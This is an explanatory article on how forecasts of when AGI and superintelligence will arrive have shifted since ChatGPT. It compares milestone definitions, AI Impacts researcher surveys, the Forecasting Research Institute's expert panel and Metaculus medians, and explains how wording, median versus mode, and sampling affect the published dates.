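# When AGI and superintelligence are expected: how forecasts changed as language models scaled up

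## What the forecasts are about and how they are stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers, professional forecasters and AI lab leaders have moved their expected dates for both earlier. Some of them later moved their dates partly back, and others have not moved theirs earlier at all.

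Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date when a defined milestone will arrive. Two timelines may differ because the forecasters disagree about the world, because one has a harder milestone in mind, or because one reports a median and the other a most likely year.

### The milestones

The charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and it gives no test for whether a system qualifies. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*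 (2026).

AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much stricter standard than OpenAI's, which says "most" rather than "every". The survey also asks when all human occupations will become fully automatable. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out. If a change of wording can move the answer by 69 years, we can learn very little from comparing surveys that word the question differently.

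Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, has two questions on general AI, and each defines it by a list of concrete tests. The weaker one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), dates from January 2020 and requires a single system that can do several things a typical college-educated person finds easy. The system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, and score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. It must also solve the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder singled out these last two conditions in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

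The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market on another platform that mirrors the question, lists them in full:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges put difficult questions meant to unmask the machine;
- the assembly, from written instructions, of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, with suitable robotic hardware;
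- at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of academic questions;
- at least 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt.

A single unified system has to do all of this, and someone has to announce it publicly, so a system kept secret inside a laboratory would not resolve the question even if it could pass every test. A confident and credible statement from the developers would be enough, even without a demonstration.

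The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts alongside "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it set the demanding standard that AI be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. One is the Automated Coder (AC). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's model, an AI meets this standard if, placed in the present day with 5% of the company's computing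 power, it alone would get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must pass the AC test and also have what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It must match a staff of human researchers who are all as good as the company's best one. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at almost all cognitive work. AI Futures Project's test for this milestone is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. TED-AI is the milestone closest to the general sense of AGI given above, and the group uses it for "AGI" in its forecast charts.

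| Milestone | Work it covers | Level it requires | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Coding at an AI company | Replaces the entire coding staff | No |
| SAR | AI software research at such a company | Matches the best human researcher | No |
| Weakly general AI (Anthony) | A short list of tests | Typical college-educated person | No |
| General AI (Metaculus) | A short list of harder tests | High fixed scores, adversarial judges | One model car |
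| AGI (OpenAI) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not stated |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | No |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Above the 90th-percentile professional | No |
| HLMI | Every task | Better and cheaper than workers | Yes |

The table runs very roughly from easier to harder, but the order is not strict. TED-AI requires a higher level of skill than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, but the Institute's definition allows no exceptions among occupations. HLMI has to be cheap, whereas a TED-AI may use half of the country's AI-relevant computing power to do a tenth of its remote jobs. A system might qualify as TED-AI and still fail the stronger Metaculus question because it cannot assemble the model Ferrari.

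Every SAR is by definition also an AC, so no coherent forecaster can expect a SAR first. Where the definitions don't fix the order, a difference between two dates may reflect the definitions, the forecasters or both, and separating these effects requires asking the same people about both milestones. Around the start of 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI was about two and a half years later than his median for AC, which shows how large a difference the definitions alone can make.

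Even one person's forecasts can refer to different milestones. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland reconstructs Kokotajlo's medians back to 2018. The entries include forecasts for "human-machine intelligence parity", a "point of no return" and the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Lifland guessed the median for the oldest entry from the only figure he had, a 30% chance by a given year. The general direction of such a series is probably sound, but a shift of a year or two might come from differences in wording.

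Superintelligence has fewer competing definitions, and most are vague. AI Futures Project's is the most exact of those described here: the gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. For a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, the group explains how to measure such a gap. Imagine an unlimited supply of researchers from the process that produced the real ones, find the percentile at which the AI would fall among them, and convert that percentile into standard deviations from the median on a normal curve. Writing *s* for the result, the condition is

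*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × [*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)].

If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median (an invented figure), the AI must be 9 above it. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would score that high. The definition is exact on paper, but no human population is large enough to supply the comparison, so anyone applying it would have to rely on judgement.

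### Median, mode, spread and conditions

The median of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The mode is the most likely date. The two coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but AI timelines are usually skewed to the right because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but might arrive in fifty years or never. The following distribution uses invented numbers.

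| Year of arrival | Chance in each year | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 9% | 14% |
| 2029 | 12% | 26% |
| 2030 | 9% | 35% |
| 2031 | 7% | 42% |
| 2032 | 5% | 47% |
| 2033 | 4% | 51% |
| 2034–2043 | 2% | 71% |
| 2044–2060 | 1% | 88% |
| Later or never | | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2029 (the mode), but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2033 (the median). A forecaster with these beliefs could name 2029 as the most likely year and also give a 74% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2029.

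A median can also move although nobody has learned anything about the speed of AI. In this example, if 2027 and 2028 pass without the milestone, the forecaster removes the 14% assigned to those years and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.86. The mode stays at 2029, but the running total now reaches 50% only at the end of 2036, so the median has moved back three years in two years. AI Futures Project wrote in a reply to a reader that a forecaster may also become less certain when timelines lengthen, because the probability spreads over more years in the right tail.

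*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, a date that has been confused with a median forecast. A scenario has to follow one path, and this one took its year from the mode. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The choice of year also reflected Kokotajlo's own median, which was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024 but had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025. The Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers later compared the old mode with medians from AI Futures Project's new model and reported the whole difference as a delay. The group objected, but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its forecasts had moved later over those months,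 though by less than the headlines implied.

A single date also doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. In December 2025 Lifland gave 10% to an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% and 50% dates are five years apart, while the 50% and 90% dates are more than fifty years apart. Metaculus shows a range after each median, from the 25% point to the 75% point, so half of the probability lies outside it. In late October 2026, the range for the stronger of its two questions began about two years and seven months before the median and ended almost six years after it.

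The same model can give different dates depending on how it is run. A modeller can set every parameter to its median value and calculate one date, or run thousands of simulations with varying parameters and take the median date. The two results sometimes differ considerably. Many forecasters then adjust the model's output by judgement and call the result their "all-things-considered" view. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved his AC median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

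Many forecasts are conditional, and the condition is easy to omit when quoting the date. For example, AI Futures Project announced in its second-quarter update of 2026 that its dates would from then on assume that AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group admitted that it had previously been unclear, because its supplementary materials implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of its members explicitly assumed none. Someone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely would therefore expect the milestones later than these forecasts, even if they agree with every technical assumption.

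The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different condition and reports the median year given that AGI arrives before 2100. Its median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Someone with that estimate gives AGI only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by their conditional median year, so their unconditional median is later.

### How developers train and run the models

Most current forecasts rest on the progress of large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, a developer has the network predict each next word fragment in enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error. The usual measure of effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and its successor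 GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that scored well. The method works best where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

Developers can also use more computation each time a model answers a question, without changing its parameters. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or produces several answers and picks one. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command, such as to run a program or open a web page, and software carries out the command and returns the result. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

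Forecasters were reacting to a quick succession of systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. According to *AI in 2025*, a retrospective from the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers had prompted models to reason step by step since early 2022, but extensive training for better reasoning appeared only in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview. Google and Anthropic developed their own versions, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first reasoning model whose parameters anyone could download. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its own staff had been using since February. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

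### What "no saturation" can mean

People who say that scaling "continues without saturation" may mean that prediction error keeps falling as models grow, that useful abilities keep improving, that models can still score higher on the tests, or that developers can keep increasing computing power, data and spending. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

The prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, most of it ordinary. A small drop in the average may come with a large gain at proving theorems, or with no gain at anything a user would pay for. The error can also keep falling while returns diminish steeply, so that each further gain requires more input than the one before. At a plateau, by contrast, more input brings almost no gain. Critics of scaling often claim there is a plateau when their evidence is for diminishing returns.

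Language models can improve by routes other than pre-training. When Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he listed a "pretraining slowdown" among the events that had probably shaped his intuitions. At the time, reasoning models were improving through reinforcement learning and longer computation when answering. A slowdown in one form of scaling is therefore weak evidence about overall progress from scaling, though it removes a source of improvement that earlier forecasts had counted on.

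The supply of inputs depends mostly on factories, power stations and investors. Progress would slow if nobody could build or pay for the next tenfold increase in compute, even if the relation between compute and error still held. AI Futures Project expects this kind of slowdown eventually, and says chip production, investment, recruitment and energy might become limits in the near future.

A benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, is saturated when the best systems all score near the maximum, so the test no longer separates them. In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, before the end of the year was 96.5%. At that level, even a much better model could gain at most 3.5 points, so flat scores would not show whether abilities had stopped improving. A new, harder test gives scores room to rise again, but a low score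 on it doesn't prove that the abilities people care about are still improving.

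## Surveys of researchers and expert panels

The longest-running record of what AI researchers expect is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 with almost the same questions. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the first round and by 2042 in the latest.

Many experts already found similar dates plausible a decade before ChatGPT. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. They polled different groups and defined the term more loosely than AI Impacts did, so their result can't be treated as an earlier point in the AI Impacts series.

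### Four rounds of the same survey

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and four co-authors published the first round as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, and a 50% chance that all human jobs would be automated within 120 years.

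For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts went back to authors from the same two conferences between June and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The HLMI date had hardly moved, to 2059. (A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), gives it as 2060.)

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reached many more people because AI Impacts now invited around 20,000 authors from six publication venues. Respondents answered in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date fell to 2047.

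AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, and 2,052 people replied. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained, and their pooled date for HLMI was 2042. AI Impacts announced this round as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, although its 2023 round had more respondents.

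| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

The expected year barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 survey rounds, even though GPT-3 appeared in that period. The wait therefore shrank by about one year per year, as it would have if researchers had learned nothing about the speed of AI. The expected year has moved by nineteen years overall, seventeen of them between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2024.

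Some of the drop in 2023 could reflect who was invited, since four of the six venues were new to the survey. AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the wider pool gave similar answers about the risk of human extinction. This makes a large difference between the two samples less likely, but it is only indirect evidence about dates.

### How many answers become one year

The published year is not any one respondent's answer, nor is it the answer of the respondent in the middle. Each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes the two steps that follow: the analyst fits a continuous probability curve to each person's three points, and then combines the curves. AI Impacts combines them by averaging. If *F*₁(*y*) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI arrives by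 year *y*, and so on for all *n* respondents, the pooled probability is

*F*(*y*) = [*F*₁(*y*) + *F*₂(*y*) + … + *F*ₙ(*y*)] / *n*,

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*y*) reaches 50%.

Adamczewski points out that both steps call for judgement. A respondent might give HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 35% within 40 (invented figures). The year in which this respondent's probability reaches 50% then comes from the fitted curve, not from the respondent, and a different family of curves through the same three points would give a different year.

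Averaging can also produce a date that most respondents would reject. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 30%, the average is 55%, so the pooled date falls before 2040 even though two of the three think a later date is more likely. A minority confident that HLMI is far off can pull the date later in the same way.

### What the wording does to the answers

These choices matter less than the wording of the question. The forecast date for "all occupations" was 75 years later than the date for "every task" in 2016, 69 years later in the 2023 survey, and 56 years later in the latest round, which put occupations at 2098. Since occupations are made up of tasks, no consistent forecaster would give occupations the later date.

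AI Impacts assigns most of its questions to respondents at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from the two questions reaching researchers with different views. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks the different definitions and question formats may contribute. Perhaps people imagine a generally very capable system when they read "every task", but look for exceptions among actual jobs when they read "all occupations".

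The size of the change between two survey rounds also depends on the question. In its summary of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts reported that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by one to five decades since the 2022 survey, fourteen months earlier. The low end of that range comes from the question about HLMI. The expected time fell much more on the question about occupations.

The other framing effect concerns the form of the answer. Some respondents get fixed years and estimate probabilities, such as the chance of HLMI within 20 years. Others get fixed probabilities and estimate years, such as when the chance of HLMI will reach 50%. Respondents given years have tended to make later forecasts than those given probabilities, although someone with a settled probability distribution would answer consistently in either format. AI Impacts keeps each respondent on one format throughout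 to avoid confusion and then pools the two groups, so a different mix of formats would have changed the headline date.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found further tensions in the 2023 answers. Respondents gave only about a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, which he thought made no sense. He argued that a machine that beats people at everything, with a quite different architecture, would not beat them only narrowly. The definition of HLMI does allow a narrow win, so these beliefs are implausible together but not contradictory. He also complained that the probabilities for various events by 2043 do not fit together, which is closer to a charge of inconsistency. Respondents probably worked out most of these answers on the spot, in a survey that takes about 15 minutes.

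Grace accepts much of this. In the FAQ she lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions as the survey's first serious limitation, and she keeps the different framings in every round so that readers can see their effect. Because the wording has stayed almost constant, much of the distortion should be the same in all four rounds and cancel out when they are compared. The shift towards earlier dates is therefore better supported than any single date. It also appears in both questions, with the date for HLMI moving five years earlier between 2023 and 2024 and the date for all occupations moving eighteen years earlier.

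### Who answers

Nine out of ten researchers invited in 2024 did not reply. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post announcing the previous round, objected that many AI researchers are not much concerned about AI's risks, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. A similar argument applies to forecast dates, because someone who thinks AGI is close has more reason to spend time on questions about it.

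AI Impacts has tried to limit this bias. It writes to every author it can reach instead of letting the survey circulate among interested people, describes the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", sends many reminders, and has paid respondents $50 each. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so few can have left because the subject annoyed them. AI Impacts also cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

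None of this shows what the majority who did not respond think. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined, but only a handful of the thousands who had not replied used it.

Some of the biases that AI Impacts can measure favour later dates. In 2023, researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI earlier than the others. According to the write-up of the latest round, staff of the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If those staff expect AGI sooner than academic researchers do, as their managers' public statements would suggest, a representative survey might produce an earlier date than 2042.

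Defenders of the survey also argue that such a broad sample dilutes the influence of enthusiasts, and the figures partly support them. Asked how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 chose the top answer, which described it as a particular interest. Among those who had thought about the subject a little or very little, AI Impacts found a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or something similarly severe, the same as for the whole sample. But this check covered risk, not timelines, and everyone invited had already chosen to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts this among the weaknesses of expert surveys, since people who join a field may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. Inviting the whole field would not correct for such optimism. A sample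 with few enthusiasts also has few people who have studied the question.

Another weakness of the latest round is that the opinions it reports were already 21 months old when it was published in September 2026. Respondents answered three months after OpenAI released o1-preview and before coding agents spread in 2025. The expected date of HLMI moved by 17 years between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2024, so it has probably moved again since, but this survey cannot show how far or in which direction.

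In a more recent but much weaker poll, from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Yet 52.4% also thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, the 22.3% figure has a margin of error of about eight points, and the definition is far looser than that of HLMI, so the poll does not show that the profession's median forecast has moved from 2042 to the present decade.

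### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute chose AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists instead of inviting everyone who had published. It asks them new questions every month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them. Because many of the same people take part repeatedly, a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in the sample.

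In wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a system that meets a 90th-percentile standard on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year under the same assumption was 2047.

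Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. This date is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all, but it is the better one to compare with forecasts that don't make the assumption.

Either way, the date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, which is odd because HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human workers, whereas LEAP's AGI can exclude physical work and cost five times as much. The LEAP experts had also seen sixteen more months of progress. The 90th-percentile standard may explain part of the gap, and so may the presence of economists and policy researchers on the panel. The methods also differ, since AI Impacts averages whole distributions while the Institute reports medians. The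 size of each effect is unknown, so the eight-year gap between 2042 and 2050 is very weak evidence about whether machine-learning researchers expect such systems sooner than other experts do.

The event in the LEAP question is also panelists' agreement that AGI has arrived, and they might recognise AGI only some years after it appeared or accept an impressive system that fell short. The Institute words questions this way so that it can eventually score them, but the practice has caused a problem before. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised an earlier question in which forecasters estimated what share of the panel in 2030 would say that progress had followed a "rapid" scenario. The Institute had reported these estimates as probabilities of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and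 expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 10% to say so if it does not. The forecaster should then answer 26% (0.2 × 90% plus 0.8 × 10%), not 20%. The LEAP team corrected its wording and maintained that its main findings still stood. The AGI question in wave 8 avoids this particular mistake because it asks for a probability.

Wave 8 cannot show whether the panel's expected date for AGI has changed, because the question that the Institute repeated from the first wave, in the summer of 2025, instead asked how important AI would be by 2040. Panelists answered using the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise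 of humans.

| Mean expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who took part in both waves. Their expectations rose, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, moved about twice as far as the experts. But despite nine months of fast progress, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. In the latest wave the experts put a 35% chance on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10.

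The forecasts behind these averages vary widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of this variation to disagreement between experts and about half to the uncertainty that each expert expressed. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put that chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower.

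### Opinion and forecasting skill

As Grace notes in the FAQ, the experts' answers differ so much that most of them must be far from the truth. The average could still be accurate if the errors in each direction cancel out, but not if the whole field shares a mistake, which a survey would not reveal.

Knowing how to train a neural network is also a different skill from judging how long a technology will take. Superforecasters earned their record mainly on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a comparable record on AGI. Their date for AGI is within three years of the experts' date, but this is mild reassurance at best, since both groups follow the same news. Short-range questions have not been easy for them either. Before wave 8 closed, a new model reached the range that the panel's medians gave for the end of 2026 on a measure of how long a software task AI can complete.

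80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecasters, concluded that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. It treated the arrival of AGI before 2030 as within the range of expert opinion, though many experts disagree. On that reading, the surveys are a reason not to dismiss early dates, but they are not strong evidence for them.

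Grace defends the surveys by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future of AI, and that the guesses of a large group of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever happens to be deciding. She would treat the numbers as rough estimates that call for closer analysis. Surveys can also test claims about what experts believe. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence, so those leaders cannot claim to speak for the wider field. Survey results also contradict the claim that only people with a product to sell expect human-level AI within a couple of decades. The pooled forecast of 1,580 published researchers, among whom the big companies are probably under-represented, gives it even odds by 2042.

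## Forecasting platforms and the public revisions of individual experts

Surveys of researchers record opinion once every year or two. Forecasters on Metaculus can change their answers on any day, and the site scores them on accuracy, so its record shows much more precisely when opinion changed. The median forecast dates for its two questions on general AI fell by decades after 2020, rose by up to three years, and fell again in the autumn of 2026.

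### The Metaculus medians since 2020

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| By February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 |
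| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The starting point means little because, according to The Decoder, only about 20 people had answered the weaker question at first, compared with 747 by the spring of 2023.

The Decoder attributed the steep fall of 2022 and 2023 to recent advances, especially in language models. Most of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar, who wrote up a 2022 forecasting tournament together with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded both medians on 31 October 2022, a month before the release. The median for the weaker question had already dropped from 2042 to 2028, and the median for the stronger one from 2057 to 2040. One team in the tournament credited "astounding" models such as GPT-3, LaMDA, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The researchers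 whom AI Impacts surveyed that summer had barely moved their date for HLMI, so the Metaculus crowd seems to have reacted about a year before the profession.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025 and 2026

A median can drift later because progress disappoints, because the tests turn out to be awkward, or only because time passes without the event. For the weaker question, the passing of time is enough to explain the drift. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, about 34% of the probability fell before 20 June 2026. Removing that part and rescaling the rest puts the median in May 2029. The median Metaculus displayed on 20 June 2026 was June 2028, eleven months earlier, so the forecast had moved later by less than it would have if forecasters' beliefs had not changed.

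The time remaining until the median date followed a similar pattern. It was about 24 months in late October 2025, when the median for Anthony's question was October 2027, and still 24 or 25 months in June and July 2026. By 26 October 2026 it had fallen to ten months.

For the stronger question, the Metaculus forecast was April 2030 in a copy of the page stored by February 2025, and July 2032 by 9 August 2025. The same calculation with these figures gives a date somewhere in 2031, so forecasters must also have become more pessimistic during those months.

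The criteria are awkward, which could explain that pessimism. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the original text of the weaker question, used the label "AGI" for tests that were later labelled "weakly general AI". It allows a system fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data and less than 100 hours of play to learn Montezuma's Revenge. A developer who trains on much of the public web would struggle to prove that a model had seen so few SAT papers, and has no commercial reason to attempt the game. A model might therefore be able to pass every test without anyone demonstrating it.

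Some forecasters bet on this basis. When a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. The market later stood at 29%, and one participant bet against it, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single unified system.

But the tests were equally awkward in 2023, when the median was January 2026. Fixed criteria can make a forecast date later than it would otherwise be, but they can't explain a change in the date unless forecasters start to read them more carefully. Forecasters may have done that with the weaker question as its date approached. This explanation fits the stronger question poorly, because that question includes neither the SAT nor the Atari game. The stronger question does require a robot to build a model car, and 80,000 Hours points out that robotics lags behind other abilities. But individual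 forecasters whose definitions leave out physical work also moved their dates later in 2025. The stronger question's date more likely moved that year because forecasters became less confident that AI would progress quickly.

The criteria matter more to the latest forecast. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's 25th percentile for the weaker question was 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier. A past date is possible because the question resolves to the day someone publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judges accept it later. Some of that probability may come from people who had not updated their answers. The rest comes from people who think such a system may already exist and whose remaining doubt is whether anyone will certify it.

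Neither question is a good guide to when AI could take over most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours considers the stronger one too strict because it requires robotics, and too loose because it doesn't test whether a system can pursue a long project or have a new scientific idea. An AI could meet its criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### Markets and a tournament with similar tests

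In April 2026, Manifold's copy of the stronger question gave an expected date in 2036, about three years later than the Metaculus median that spring. The two forecasts may still be consistent, because an expected date is an average, and a few forecasts for the second half of the century make an average later while hardly affecting a median. The market is also small and uses play money, so a trader gains almost nothing by correcting a price when the bet may not pay out for a decade.

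*Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes another set of Manifold markets, one for each coming year, that define AGI as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. The post describes this definition as closer to what people mean by AGI than Metaculus's lists of criteria, and suggests that the different criteria may explain why the two platforms give different dates. However, nobody can say in advance what would settle such a market.

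The 2022 tournament allows a cleaner comparison between superforecasters and the Metaculus crowd. Its question about "advanced AI" combined the adversarial Turing test, academic questions and programming problems from the stronger Metaculus question with Montezuma's Revenge from the weaker one, and left out the model car. The median superforecaster expected this by 2060, and the median expert in the tournament by 2046. On the day these forecasts closed, the forecast on the stronger Metaculus question was 2040. The superforecasters' date was thus twenty years later than the Metaculus crowd's, even though their question did not require robotics. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. The gap is consistent with this, but does not show which group was more accurate.

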